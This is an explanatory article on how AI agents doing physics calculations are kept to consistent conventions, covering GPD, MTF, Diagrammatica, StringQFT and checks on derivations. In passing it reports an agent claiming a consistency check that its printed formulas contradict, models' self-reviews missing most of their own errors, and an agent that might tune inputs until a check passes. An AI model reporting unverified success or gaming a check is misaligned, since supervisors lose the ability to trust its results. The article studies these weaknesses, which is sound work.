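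In *Add a deslopification gate for finalized manuscripts*, davidturturean (2026) proposes an addition to GPD in which an agent polishes the prose of a finished paper and a program checks each edit. The program extracts the formulas, the citations, the numbers inside formulas and the status of theorems before and after the edit, and rejects the edit if any of them has changed. The check has gaps, but it would stop a model from flipping a sign in a formula while improving a sentence. The tests include edits with deliberate changes of this kind, which the program has to reject.

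CodeRabbit, an automated code reviewer, found that the program missed formulas between double dollar signs, a common way to set off an equation. It also found that the program treated an unreadable file as an empty one, so a comparison could pass because there was nothing to compare. Even with both faults repaired, the check would not protect conventions stated in words. An edit that changed "mostly-minus metric" to "mostly-plus metric" would pass because the phrase contains no formula. The proposal was still open as of the June 2026 discussion.

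### MTF: conventions in every prompt

MTF, a separate research pipeline, shows more clearly how agents can receive a lock. Its agents try to explain experimental puzzles, such as an unexpected plateau in a material's electrical resistivity. Some search the literature for hypotheses, others fit the hypotheses to data, and a reviewer examines the results. MTF's *GPD Physics Verification* explains how the pipeline uses GPD's tools.

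At the start of the literature phase, MTF requests the default conventions once for each field of physics in its configuration. It stores the result and puts it in the prompt of every later agent, so agents start with the conventions even if they never open the right file. However, the procedure has no step for the user to confirm them, and if the configuration lists the wrong field, the agents get the wrong defaults. MTF can detect the field automatically, but this is off by default.

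Conventions are harder to fix when a puzzle spans several fields, because the fields' defaults may conflict. One of MTF's sample commands investigates the cooling of neutron stars and selects three fields: general relativity, nuclear physics, and atomic, molecular and optical physics. In work on gravity, physicists often set Newton's constant and the speed of light to 1, which gives mass the units of length. In the ħ = c = 1 units common in nuclear physics, mass has units of inverse length. The metric signatures may differ too, since Gautheron found the mostly-plus signature far more common in gravitation than in particle phenomenology. If the three sets of defaults disagree, every agent gets the same contradictory prompt and has to choose which conventions to follow. MTF doesn't describe a rule for resolving these conflicts.

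MTF also checks the conventions in a fitting agent's code before the code runs, because a fit can completely hide a wrong factor. Suppose the hypothesis is the scalar force from the earlier example, and the code leaves out the 4π in g²e^(−mr)/(4πr). The program adjusts g² until the curve matches the data. The resulting curve has the same χ², the usual measure of fit, as the correct one, but the value of g² is too small by a factor of 4π, or about 12.6.

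If the check finds a violation, MTF records it and lets the agent try once more with a description of the violation in its context. One retry should be enough to fix an oversight, but a model that reverted to the textbook form out of habit could do so again. MTF's documentation doesn't state what happens after a second failure, or how the check recognizes a violation. A check that only looks for a declared label in the code would pass the missing 4π if the label were correct.

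Two of MTF's other checks would miss the errors from the static-source example. The first tests whether each hypothesis behaves sensibly in general limits, including zero coupling. The mixed result +g²/(4πr) passes because it vanishes when g is zero, just as the correct −g²/(4πr) does. The second ranks a model that fails dimensional analysis below one that passes but has a worse fit. It would miss a flipped sign or a missing 4π because neither changes the dimensions.

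MTF also runs without GPD's checks if GPD isn't installed or if the user turns them off to work faster. Another sample command selects only GPD's verification and error tools, which leaves out the tool that supplies conventions. A supervisor who sees a finished result should therefore check that the run stored a set of conventions.

### No measured effect on errors

Neither Physical Superintelligence nor MTF has published a measurement of how much the lock or the code check reduces errors. Physical Superintelligence lists three papers from 2026 that cite or acknowledge GPD, one of them co-written by Halverson, who is affiliated with the company. The papers show that physicists find GPD useful, but not how many convention errors it caught or missed. Schwartz's project can't provide that measurement either, because it was a single calculation and its conventions were in ordinary files.

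The company calls GPD "a scalpel, not an autopilot" and advises users to treat each turn of an agent like a graduate student's work. It recommends that new users start in a supervised mode with frequent checkpoints. Halverson also writes that people remain responsible for correctness when AI speeds up parts of an analysis.

The lock probably prevents some errors, because an agent that would otherwise have to guess which signature an earlier agent used can look it up in the record. Agents may still depart from a convention they have just read, and the only evidence from a long project of how often they do is Schwartz's complaint.

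### When the lock itself is wrong

A convention lock makes the agents in a project agree with one another. If the lock is wrong, they may agree on a wrong result, and how much damage follows depends on what is wrong with the lock.

The mildest case is a valid convention that the user didn't want. If every agent follows a mostly-plus lock but the user prefers mostly minus, the physics is still correct and someone can convert the final formulas. The conversion is fairly easy because the difference is the same everywhere, as it was with the orbiter's pound-seconds.

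A lock that records the wrong convention for existing material is much worse. Suppose an old project folder contains the propagator −i/(p² + m²), which is written in the mostly-plus signature, but `map-research` records the signature as mostly minus. Agents in each new phase follow the lock and substitute p² = −k², which turns the propagator into i/(k² − m²). For a massless scalar, they all find that the sources repel, so a comparison across phases shows no disagreement. Without the lock, some agents would probably have used p² = +k² and found attraction, and the disagreement would have given the supervisor a reason to investigate.

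The lock can also be wrong while the derivation is right, as with the xz-plane in Schwartz's paper. A checker that relied on the lock would then report a failure in correct work. In a system like MTF's, the agent would get a second attempt and a message that in effect told it to introduce the lock's error into the derivation.

GPD's memory of past mistakes could spread a wrong convention even further. MTF's agents can add error patterns to a store that persists between sessions, and later runs look up its "convention-pitfall" entries before they start. A correct entry can help later projects avoid the same mistake. But if an agent misjudged a sign and recorded the wrong lesson, the error would also affect projects that never used the original lock.

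Schwartz found some of the errors in his project by comparing the draft with Claude's notes, but he also used standard checks that didn't depend on those notes. In one, he had Claude check that the prediction doesn't depend on an arbitrary energy scale that the method introduces. In another, Claude expanded the new formula and compared it with the ordinary calculation in the region where both apply. Schwartz reports that each of these checks revealed bugs in the equations or the code. Claude didn't know which checks to run, but once he named one, Claude finished it in about five minutes.

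A supervisor could apply the same kind of check to a new lock before the first phase begins. The lock is short enough to read in full, and one calculation with a known answer can test several of its entries together. For example, if an agent derived the force between two static sources from the old folder's propagator and the recorded signature, it would find repulsion instead of attraction, and the supervisor would know that either the propagator or the signature was wrong.

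## Diagrammatica: tools that fix the conventions for the model

An agent that has just read a convention lock can still write a formula from memory that follows a different convention. Diagrammatica, a toolkit that Menzo and colleagues released in March 2026, leaves the model far fewer formulas to write. The model fills in a short description of a Feynman diagram, and a program turns it into code for FeynCalc, runs the code and returns the result. Particle physicists already use FeynCalc widely for their algebra (Shtabovenko, Mertig and Orellana, 2023, *FeynCalc 10*).

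### What the model fills in

The description is a JSON object, a set of named fields that people and programs can both read.

| Field | What the model enters | What the entry settles |
|---|---|---|
| Initial and final particles | Label, spin, optional mass | How the program sums and averages over spins |
| Vertex type | One of 20 forms of interaction | The form of the vertex, including the sign in front of γ5 |
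| Coupling | A symbol or a number | The strength, in the normalization of the vertex type |
| Propagators | Label, spin, channel | Which particle the others exchange, and how |
| Color factor | A number | How many copies of a quark to count |
| Topology hints (optional) | How the lines connect | The arrangement of the diagram |

The tool schema, which is the fixed list of inputs and their permitted values, accepts only the 20 vertex types and a few aliases, such as "yukawa" for "scalar". No field sets the metric signature, the Fourier convention or the units, so a model can't set them wrongly. For decay products, the generated code uses p₁·p₂ = (M² − m₁² − m₂²)/2, which holds in the mostly-minus signature.

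Choosing a vertex type also fixes the sign of the γ5 term. The type for scalar particles uses gS + gPγ5, while the type for vector particles uses gV − gAγ5. A model that takes gA from a paper that writes gV + gAγ5 has to flip the sign of gA before entering it.

The program uses the same description for two kinds of calculation. One is exact and covers decays into two particles and collisions of two particles that produce two particles. The other is a rough estimate from couplings, masses and the number of particles. Before an estimate, the program checks that charge is conserved, that fermions (particles such as electrons and quarks) are paired, and that no products are heavier than their parent.

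### The developers' argument

The developers argue that a computer algebra system can't catch a convention error the way a compiler rejects a program that adds a number to a word, because both versions of a formula are valid algebra. They conclude that reliability depends less on how well the model knows the conventions than on whether the tool's interface contains them. Their argument goes a little too far, since fieldsmith does detect a wrong sign when two parts of a calculation depend on it. But they are right that the software has nothing to check against for most of the mixtures described so far.

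They divide a model's uncertainty about its next action into three parts:

- Task uncertainty is doubt about what to calculate. A clear request reduces it, although a model that has never read quantum field theory would remain unsure.
- Context uncertainty comes from having to find the relevant item in a long context. Loading a whole manual increases it.
- Execution uncertainty is doubt about how to carry out a step that the request has already specified. Conventions mostly belong here.

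The developers express each part as an entropy in bits. A choice among n equally likely options has an entropy of log₂ n, so a choice among ten has about 3.3 bits.

Their example is the decay of a scalar particle of mass M into a fermion and an antifermion, with the coupling gS + gPγ5. The calculation has six steps:

1. Write the amplitude.
2. Square it and sum over the spins.
3. Take the trace of the Dirac matrices.
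4. Replace the products of momenta with masses.
5. Multiply by the factor for the available momenta, |p|/(8πM²), where |p| is the momentum of either product.
6. Simplify.

For products of equal mass m, and with β² = 1 − 4m²/M², the result is

Γ = (Mβ/8π) (gS²β² + gP²).

Only the first step depends on the physics of the particular decay. The others are mechanical, but a model that writes its own FeynCalc code has to make about 15 critical choices along the way. Some mistakes are hard to notice. For example, the antifermion's mass must enter the spin sum with a minus sign, and a plus sign swaps the roles of gS and gP. The swap has no effect if the decay products are massless, but if each has 40% of the parent's mass, the calculated rate for a decay through gS alone is 2.8 times too high. Getting the sign of γ5 wrong in the conjugate vertex is much easier to notice, because it makes the gP term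 negative and can produce a negative decay rate.

The developers calculate that a model making 15 choices, with a 5% chance of error at each, has a 46% chance of getting them all right. At a 2% error rate, the chance is 74%. They also estimate that the free-form calculation has at most about 45 to 75 bits of entropy, assuming 10 to 30 plausible options per choice. With the tool, the model fills in three to five fields with about ten options each, which gives at most 10 to 17 bits.

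None of these numbers is a measurement. The developers assumed the error rates, the number of options and the independence of the errors. If a model also made errors in 5% of the fields, its chance of a correct description would be 77% to 86%, which is better than 46% but far from certain. (Fields that ask about spins may well be easier than signs in a trace, so the real figure could be higher.)

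Entropy also measures how much a model's choices vary, not whether they are right. A model that always reverts to the same wrong textbook formula has no execution uncertainty. The strong-prior errors in QFT-Bench and Schwartz's complaint about Claude suggest that such confident errors are common, and the developers' argument doesn't account for them. Their tool can still prevent such an error, but only when the program sets the convention involved.

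### Tool calls, or text at the moment of decision

The developers compare two remedies for execution uncertainty. Their main remedy restricts the model to tool calls. The other lets the model do the derivation itself but supplies the right convention when the derivation requires it.

In their account, the restriction gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's knowledge or context. It also makes supervision easier, because an expert can read a few fields instead of pages of code. But it limits the model to what the designers anticipated, so the model can't find an unexpected relation between two results or try a new way of writing a theory.

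Supplied text, by contrast, leaves the model limited only by its own reasoning, but it only makes the right choice more likely. The developers stress that the text should arrive when the model has to make the choice. A passage of about 200 tokens at that moment addresses exactly the ambiguity at hand, whereas with a manual loaded at the start, the model has to find the relevant line later. For this purpose, Diagrammatica includes a lookup tool and 25 linked documents on topics such as Feynman rules, spin sums and the use of FeynCalc.

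Diagrammatica recommends tools for mechanical steps, such as traces, and free reasoning for strategic decisions, such as which process to study. A model could also derive a result freely and then check it with a tool call.

This division seems sensible, but the developers didn't test the two remedies against each other. The lookup tool isn't listed among the tools for either benchmark, and neither benchmark was run with a model that wrote its own FeynCalc code. Each benchmark describes one session with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so there is no success rate or measured benefit. Several stronger models have appeared since, and some of the 15 choices may be easy for them.

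### A catalogue of decay rates

In the first benchmark, the agent had to find the rate of every decay of one particle into two through a single vertex, for particles of spin 0, 1/2 and 1. Without further human input, it made 66 tool calls in 29 minutes and produced 19 formulas and a 12-page document. It then compared four rates with reference values from a particle-physics database.

| Decay | Calculated | Reference | Ratio |
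|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs boson to b quark and antiquark | 1.91 MeV | 1.96 MeV | 0.98 |
| Z boson to electron and positron | 83.9 MeV | 83.9 MeV | 1.00 |
| W boson to electron and neutrino | 227.2 MeV | 228.9 MeV | 0.99 |
| Top quark to W boson and b quark | 1.479 GeV | 1.424 GeV | 1.04 |

The small differences are expected because the calculation leaves out higher-order corrections. The agreement rules out a wrong factor of 2 or 4π in these four cases.

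The session log contains several failures that the agent handled. One FeynCalc script timed out, and a second attempt succeeded. Two of the 17 special limits also timed out, and the agent derived them itself from related formulas. In the rough estimate for the top quark, the agent described the decay as producing a W boson and an anti-b quark. The program rejected this because the decay didn't conserve charge, and the agent corrected it.

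The top-quark mistake occurred because the agent made the lighter fermion an antiparticle in every decay of a spin-1/2 particle. A physicist would normally keep the number of fermions minus antifermions constant. The developers accept the agent's version as a legitimate entry in a complete list and suggest that a line in the prompt would have changed it. But the two versions give different formulas, because changing a fermion into an antifermion reverses the sign of its mass in the spin sum. For example, when a fermion of mass 3 decays into a fermion and a scalar of mass 1 each, the catalogue's formula for the scalar coupling gS gives one fifth of the rate of the ordinary decay. The charge check can't catch this in a general formula, because the particles have no charges.

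### Errors that the tools did not eliminate

The developers claim that putting conventions into schema fields "eliminates entire classes of silent errors by construction". That holds for the choices the program makes itself. For example, a model can't get the sign in a spin sum wrong when the program writes the spin sum. But the published catalogue contains at least three further wrong or inconsistent factors, which the developers don't mention.

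The first error probably arose after the algebra was finished. The agent calculated many rates in two equivalent forms, one with couplings gV and gA and the other with left- and right-handed couplings gL and gR. When gL = gR, both forms describe the same interaction and must agree. For a vector particle of mass M that decays into two fermions of mass m, the first form contains 2M⁴ + 4m²M² and the second contains 2M⁴ + m²M². The first form is correct. The term that mixes gL and gR in the second form is half as large as it should be, which makes the rate up to 25% too small.

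Three other formulas have the same fault. For one of them, the agent wrote that setting gL = gR reproduces the simpler formula, "confirming consistency", although the printed versions disagree. Mathematica had found differences of exactly zero in all six comparisons, so the agent most likely lost the factor while writing the catalogue. Diagrammatica saves results in files so that later tools can read them without copying, but the agent wrote the catalogue as a text for people.

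The second case is a scalar that decays into two vector particles through a product of their field strengths. The list of vertex types gives this vertex a strength of g, but the catalogue's rate is four times what that vertex produces. The rate would be right if g multiplied the product of the field strengths in the Lagrangian, because the vertex would then be twice as large. A user can't tell which definition applies. For example, the axion is a hypothetical particle whose decay into two photons has the rate g²m³/(64π) in the usual normalization. Its vertex looks exactly like one on Diagrammatica's list, but the catalogue's formula gives g²m³/(8π), which is eight times too large. A factor of 4 comes from the definition of g, and the other factor of 2 arises because the formula assumes different particles, while the two photons are identical.

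The third error concerns a heavy vector particle of mass M that decays into two lighter ones of mass m. Diagrammatica lists the vertex as "triple gauge", the interaction that connects a Z boson with two W bosons. That vertex is a sum of three terms, which together give a rate proportional to (1 − 4x)^(3/2) (1 + 20x + 12x²), where x = m²/M². The catalogue has (1 − 4x)^(3/2) (1 − 4x + 12x²), which is the result from the first term alone. The two rates agree when M is much larger than m, but the catalogue's rate is 4.8 times too small at M = 3m and nine times too small close to the minimum mass for the decay.

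If the incomplete vertex is in the code generator, every model that uses the tool will get the same wrong rate, however good it is at physics. The schema can't prevent this error and gives the model no chance to correct it. The comparisons with known decays couldn't reveal it either, since no Standard Model particle decays into two others through this vertex. They also couldn't reveal the missing factor of 2 or the exchange of fermions and antifermions. The W boson and the top quark decay with gR = 0, which removes the affected term, and the electron's mass is too small to matter for the Z boson.

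A better test would use heavy products and both couplings at once, because a wrong sign would then change the answer. The full triple-gauge rate is a standard result, so one comparison with a published formula would have exposed the missing terms.

### Rare muon decays

In the second benchmark, the agent had to find how many extra electron-positron pairs a muon decay can produce and still be detectable in experiments. The agent used a program to list the diagrams and estimated the share of muons that decay in each way. For one and two pairs, it also ran MadGraph, a program that calculates rates numerically.

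| Extra pairs | Diagrams | Rough estimate | MadGraph | Measured or published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.86 | – | about 1 |
| 1 | 18 | 1.85 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.56 × 10⁻⁵ | (3.4 ± 0.4) × 10⁻⁵, measured |
| 2 | 1,122 | 1.89 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.34 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.93 × 10⁻¹⁰, calculated |
| 3 | 149,400 | 8.26 × 10⁻¹³ | – | – |

A share of 2.86 is impossible, but the estimates are meant to be right only to an order of magnitude. For three pairs, the agent scaled its estimate down to about 10⁻¹³ and expected roughly 250 events in the first phase of Mu3e, a planned muon experiment. The program lost its connection while listing the diagrams for four pairs, so the agent extrapolated and concluded that four pairs might be detectable after later upgrades.

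This study shows that an agent can plan a long calculation and combine several programs, but it provides little evidence about conventions. Its estimates may be off by a factor of 4, so they can't reveal a wrong factor of 2, and they ignore the relative signs of diagrams. In their published summary of the study, the developers describe a positive muon decaying into an electron instead of a positron, an error that Diagrammatica's charge check would have caught.

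### Entering a coupling from someone else's Lagrangian

The model still has to translate the user's Lagrangian into the fields of the description, and the schema can't check the translation. For example, physicists use two numbers for the Higgs boson's coupling to the b quark.

The Higgs field has a constant value v in empty space, about 246 GeV according to the Particle Data Group's *Status of Higgs Boson Physics* (2026). Textbooks often define the Yukawa coupling y so that the quark's mass is yv/√2. The Lagrangian term that makes the Higgs boson decay is then −(y/√2)hb̄b, where h is the Higgs boson field and b is the quark field. With a quark mass of 2.79 GeV, the value appropriate at the Higgs boson's energy, y is 0.0160, but the coefficient of hb̄b has magnitude y/√2, or 0.0113.

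Diagrammatica's scalar vertex contains the coupling without a √2, so it requires the second number. If the model reads "y = 0.0160" in the user's text and enters it under the vertex type "yukawa", the description is valid and the program calculates correctly, but the decay rate comes out at 3.8 MeV instead of 1.9 MeV. For a new particle with no measured rate, such an answer would look reasonable, though somebody would notice the error for the Higgs boson.

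The minus sign in the Lagrangian is harmless here because only one diagram contributes.

The developers' example of a description has a similar mismatch. It combines the quark mass of 2.79 GeV with a coupling of 0.017, which is neither of the two numbers above. Multiplying that coupling by 246 GeV gives a mass of about 4.2 GeV, the b quark's mass as defined at a much lower energy. The coupling produces a rate of 4.3 MeV, and the agent's first rough estimate for this decay was 4.31 MeV. The description had passed every check, and the agent noticed the problem later, when a bar ran off the top of a chart comparing its result with another. It then corrected the mass.

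The developers are right that an expert can read such a description at a glance, but to judge the coupling, the expert also has to know what the vertex type implies. The program could print the term it is about to use, for example "+0.0160 hb̄b", next to the user's Lagrangian. This would declare the convention for the one choice that the schema leaves open.

### Calculations outside the schema

Exact results are available only for single diagrams with no loops and two final particles. In the developers' example of what this excludes, a scalar connects two kinds of fermion through two couplings, c₁₂ and c₂₁, and both contribute to the same decay. Quantum mechanics requires adding the two amplitudes before squaring, but each tool call accepts one coupling and returns one rate. If the couplings are equal real numbers, a model that makes two calls and adds the rates gets half the correct rate.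 A model that recognized the problem could avoid it by adding the couplings first.

Electron-positron scattering, one of the convention-independent problems in QFT-Bench, raises the same difficulty. Two diagrams contribute, with a relative minus sign because electrons are fermions. Diagrammatica can calculate each one, but its published design has no step that combines them before squaring, so the model has to supply the minus sign.

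An agent can work around such a limit. In the first benchmark, it could also write files, run ordinary commands and send its own scripts to FeynCalc, and it used a script for the six comparisons between coupling forms. It would probably write FeynCalc code in the same way for a calculation outside the schema, and the model would then make all 15 choices itself again.

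## StringQFT: a convention passed with each calculation

Diagrammatica has fixed conventions, so a model must convert a coupling from a paper before entering it. StringQFT includes a tool that does this kind of conversion. The model enters the numbers as it found them, plus one more number that specifies their convention.

*StringQFT* (Yu, 2026) is a textbook collection with software, released in November 2026. Its 18 volumes (3,795 pages) cover ways of constructing quantum field theories from string theory, which describes particles as tiny strings. The text comes with 19 calculation tools. Each has a declaration of the inputs it accepts and the size of problem it can handle, and is linked to the relevant textbook material. Yu developed the books and code with help from Claude and GPT models.

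### From a passage to an answer

An agent would use the tools in four steps:

1. It searches the textbook for the passage that defines the convention. In Yu's example, the query "multicover winding sine pole" finds section 8.3 of volume V. The search program returns the section's text and formulas, its location in the PDF, and a hash (a fingerprint of the source file) that lets a supervisor confirm which edition the agent used.
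2. It writes its numbers in the form the tool requires and adds the convention.
3. It calls the tool.
4. It returns the result together with the passage, so that a reader can look up what the numbers mean.

The search program only compares words. It may find nothing if a question uses another name for the same object. A matching passage may rest on different assumptions, or the definition the agent needs may be in an earlier section of the chapter. Yu therefore recommends inspecting a passage before using it.

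### Two coefficients and a scale of 3

Yu's worked example comes from a part of string theory in which six dimensions of space form a shape called a Calabi-Yau threefold. A moving string sweeps out a surface, which can wrap around spheres and other closed surfaces inside the threefold. The Gromov-Witten coefficients are weighted counts of the ways the string's surface can wrap. Each coefficient has a genus and a degree. The genus is the number of holes in the string's surface (zero for a sphere), and the degree measures how much the surface wraps.

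Physicists collect the coefficients in a series in the string coupling λ, which measures how readily strings split and join. The genus-zero coefficients multiply 1/λ², the genus-one coefficients multiply 1, and the genus-two coefficients multiply λ². An author can use a different coupling u, for example with λ = 3u. Since 1/λ² then equals 1/(9u²), every genus-zero coefficient becomes one ninth as large, although the physics is the same.

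The tool `gv_inverse` converts these coefficients into another set of numbers, the Gopakumar-Vafa invariants, which count particles. Yu's request contains the genus-zero coefficients 5/9 for degree one and −11/72 for degree two, and a scale of 3, which means λ = 3u. The calculation takes two steps:

1. Multiplying by 3² = 9 undoes the scale and gives 5 and −11/8.
2. A surface that wraps twice around a degree-one sphere has degree two, so the second coefficient includes these double covers. Each counts as 1/8, so five of them contribute 5/8. Subtracting this leaves −11/8 − 5/8 = −2.

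The tool returns 5 and −2, and Yu prints the same arithmetic.

The 1/8 follows from a formula in Gopakumar and Vafa (1998), *M-Theory and Topological Strings-II*. If there are n particles of genus zero, surfaces that wrap k times contribute

n / (k (2 sin(kλ/2))²)

to the series. For small λ the sine is nearly equal to its argument, so this becomes n/(k³λ²), and a double cover has the weight 1/2³. According to Mariño, in *Enumerative geometry and knot invariants*, researchers first found this weight experimentally, from patterns in the coefficients, and derived it later.

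If the agent sends the same two coefficients with a scale of 1, the first result is 5/9 and the second is −11/72 − 5/72 = −2/9. Both must be wrong, because the correct values are integers.

The tool accepts only integers and exact fractions, so the test for a whole number is exact. If it accepted 0.5556 in place of 5/9, the first result would be 5.0004, and someone would have to decide whether that counts as a whole number.

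Passing the scale with each call makes sense because it changes so often. Yu's chapter has a worked demonstration with λ = 2u and an exercise with a scale of 1, and the example for agents uses a scale of 3. A single project-wide setting would be wrong for two of the three. The output needs no convention label because the particle counts are the same whichever coupling convention is used.

### Why the results must be whole numbers

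Gopakumar and Vafa studied the same threefold in M-theory, a relative of string theory that contains membranes. A membrane wrapped around a surface in the threefold looks like a particle from outside, and the invariants count these particles, so they must be integers. Some particles count with a minus sign, depending on their spin, so an invariant can be −2 but not 5/9.

This was a physicists' argument, and *The Gopakumar-Vafa finiteness conjecture* (2021) notes that Gopakumar and Vafa gave no direct mathematical definition of their numbers. Mathematicians instead took the formula as the definition, which left them to prove that the numbers it produces are whole. Ionel and Parker (2013) proved this for every Calabi-Yau threefold in *The Gopakumar-Vafa formula for symplectic manifolds*. They divided the wrapped surfaces into clusters, each around a core surface, and deformed each cluster into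 a standard one whose contribution they could calculate. They then showed that the changes during this deformation came only from clusters of higher degree or genus, which they could treat the same way.

If a table comes from a real threefold, a fraction in the output therefore proves that something is wrong. `gv_inverse` reports the positions of any fractions but can't identify the cause, which could be the scale or a coefficient the agent miscopied. The theorem doesn't apply to invented tables, and Yu warns that the tool can't show that a table describes real particles.

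### Wrong scales that still give whole numbers

The tool cannot determine the correct scale. The agent has to find it in the paper the coefficients came from, and the notation there may not help. Gopakumar and Vafa call the coupling λ, while Mariño calls it gₛ. Ionel and Parker call it t, which is Mariño's letter for the area of a surface. In *The Gopakumar-Vafa finiteness conjecture*, u stands for −e^(it), which is different from Yu's u.

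At genus zero, the results are proportional to the square of the declared scale. For Yu's two coefficients, some wrong scales produce fractions and others don't:

| Declared scale | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Whole numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/9 | −2/9 | No |
| 2 | 20/9 | −8/9 | No |
| 3 (correct) | 5 | −2 | Yes |
| 6 | 20 | −8 | Yes |
| 9 | 45 | −18 | Yes |

Every scale that is a multiple of 3 passes. Yu's example also includes a round trip, in which a second tool, `gv_forward`, turns the counts back into coefficients and the program compares them with the input. This can't detect a wrong convention, just as a Fourier round trip within one program can't. With a scale of 6, `gv_forward` would turn 20 and −8 back into exactly 5/9 and −11/72.

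The test is weakest when the table already uses λ, so that the correct scale is 1. The correct particle counts are whole numbers, and any larger whole-number scale multiplies them by a whole number, so the wrong counts are whole too. Mariño gives the example of a threefold known as local P², whose first three genus-zero coefficients are 3, −45/8 and 244/9 and whose correct counts are 3, −6 and 27. If an agent copied Yu's request and forgot to change the 3, it would get 27, −54 and 243, which contain no fractions, and the round trip would still succeed.

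Coefficients of higher genus can expose the mistake. Particles of genus zero also contribute to them, because a string can wrap a sphere and have a tiny extra handle attached. In the formula above, each such particle adds 1/λ² at genus zero, 1/12 at genus one and λ²/240 at genus two. A change of scale affects these three terms differently, so a wrong scale that suits one row of the table usually doesn't suit the next. For local P², the degree-one coefficients are 3, 1/4 and 1/80, and the formula gives these counts:

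| Declared scale | Genus 0 | Genus 1 | Genus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | −3/4 | −3/64 |
| 3 | 27 | −2 | −1/9 |

A scale of 3 passes at genus zero and genus one but fails at genus two. The genus-two count is a fraction for every whole-number scale except 1. In Yu's example, a genus-one row would be enough to reject the scale of 6. The tool accepts coefficients up to genus five, so a supervisor could require the agent to enter at least three rows whenever the source provides them.

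Partway through their derivation, Gopakumar and Vafa replaced λ with iλ to match the usual definition, which reverses the sign of every genus-zero coefficient. The tool can't express this change because it accepts only positive scales for the coupling. A genus-zero table in the older convention would give −5 and 2 instead of 5 and −2. Neither table looks wrong, because the counts are whole numbers and can legitimately be negative.

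An agent that gets fractions might also try other scales until it gets whole numbers. If it counted up from 1, it would stop at 3 for Yu's coefficients, which happens to be correct. But it would have chosen the scale to get whole numbers, so they would no longer be independent evidence that the scale was right.

### Most conventions have no such alarm

Few quantities in physics have to be whole numbers. A force or a decay rate can take any value, so a missing 4π or a misplaced √2 doesn't make the result obviously impossible.

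Checking that answers are whole numbers catches errors in only some conventions. Yu lists three conventions that readers of the textbook must translate before they compare answers, and only one of them, the coupling, tends to produce fractions when it changes. Another is the orientation of an intersection. Reversing it flips the sign of the chiral index, which is roughly the number of left-handed particles of some kind minus the number of right-handed ones, so an index of 3 becomes −3. The third is the basis for charges, and changing it can turn the charges (1, 0) into (1, 1). In these last two cases, a wrong declaration replaces whole numbers with other whole numbers, so a program would need some other known property of the answer to detect the error.

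### No test with a language model

Yu tested the software but not whether a language model can use it. The volume V example is a fixed script that runs without a model and already contains the right search query and scale, the two choices most likely to go wrong. Nobody has measured how often a model would make these choices correctly. A fairly easy test would be to give a model tables from papers with different couplings and count how often it enters the right scale.

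In a clean installation on a Mac, the search, the calculation and the round trip all worked, and the software rejected an input with a true-or-false value in place of a coefficient. Yu didn't repeat the clean installation for the tools from the other volumes, whose declarations and limits differ.

The collection also has 1,073 questions, and a program can check the answers to 499 of them. Yu ran this program on correct, incorrect and missing answers to all 499. Yu also removed a comparison from one of the checkers and confirmed that an added test case exposed the fault. But Yu hasn't published any model's score on the questions. Yu prepared 21 examples for training models, including one on a mistake in the coupling scale, but reports no training run.

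Yu describes other limits. `gv_inverse` handles degrees up to six, and the interface returns no answer for a problem outside a tool's declared range. A successful round trip shows that the two conversions are consistent with each other, but the formula behind them could still be wrong. A supervisor can check this tool's formula independently, since Mariño prints it and so do Ionel and Parker. The agent or its supervisor still has to choose the physical model, establish that its assumptions hold and judge what the result means.

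## Testing whether a derivation kept to its declaration

Most derivations have no built-in check like StringQFT's whole-number particle counts, so somebody has to look for departures from the declaration in the derivation itself. A supervisor can compare each formula with the declaration, ask small calibration questions, check known limits and signs, or have the model derive the same physical quantity twice under opposite conventions.

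The potential between two static sources is a convenient test case. Under the four-line declaration given earlier, it must be −g²e^(−mr)/(4πr). Two additions bring in further conventions. In the first, each source also carries one unit of electric charge, so photon exchange adds a repulsion of e²/(4πr), which is 1.44 MeV at one femtometer. In the second, the scalar comes in three kinds and couples through the generators of an SU(2) symmetry. If both sources are in the "up" state, the generators multiply the scalar potential by 1/4. This variant needs a fifth line in the declaration, stating that the trace of a generator squared is 1/2.

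Suppose a model makes one of these departures:

- Signature: it substitutes p² = +k² into the mostly-minus propagator, which turns attraction into repulsion or oscillation.
- Fourier factor: it inverts the transform with (2π)^(−3/2), which makes the potential 15.7 times too strong.
- Unit of charge: it inserts the Gaussian value e = 0.085, which makes the electric repulsion 12.6 times too weak.
- Normalization: it uses the Pauli matrices as generators instead of half the Pauli matrices. The trace of a generator squared is then 2, and the scalar potential is four times too strong.

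The normalization error is treacherous because the wrong answer is −g²e^(−mr)/(4πr), the formula in every textbook.

### Comparing each formula with the declaration

The most direct test is to check each line of the derivation against the declaration. This catches p² = +k², because a static exchange has p² = −k² under the declared conventions. It also catches the factor (2π)^(−3/2) and the charge of 0.085, but it catches the Pauli matrices only if the declaration includes the fifth line. If the model skips from the propagator to the final potential, the test can't catch the substitution because it isn't written down.

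The comparison can also flag correct lines unless the checker applies the entries of a declaration together. *Black Hole Dynamics at Fifth Post-Newtonian Order* (2026) lists the mostly-minus metric as its first convention but makes an exception for spatial indices, which it contracts with plus signs. A spatial momentum squared is therefore +k² in that paper, although p² for a static exchange is still −k². A checker that used only the first entry would report a departure. The paper also writes its waves as e^(−ik·x), while the QFT-Bench problem about a spin-1 particle has the opposite sign in the exponent. Both describe the same wave because k·x changes sign with the metric, even though they look like opposite Fourier conventions.

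A model is a poor checker of its own derivation. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro work out the rules of three worlds with unfamiliar physics, make predictions from those rules and then review their own work. In 30 runs the model's earlier work contained an error, and in 22 of them its review reported none (totalled from Zhang's tables). Searching for banned words can also miss violations. In one world Zhang banned the word "density", and a model wrote "heavier per equal volume" instead.

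In a proof assistant, a program does the comparison. *Formalization of QFT* (2026) describes proofs about quantum fields in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. The project uses two Fourier transforms that differ by a factor of 2π in the exponent, because each is more convenient for some theorems. Using both is safe because each has its own definition, and the software rejects a step that applies a theorem about one to the other. But Lean takes the definitions as given. The project defines its propagator in position space by an explicit formula instead of a Fourier integral, and it proves, among other properties, that certain quantities are positive. Those proofs would still hold if the formula had an extra factor of 15.7, since 15.7 times a positive number is still positive.

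### Calibration questions

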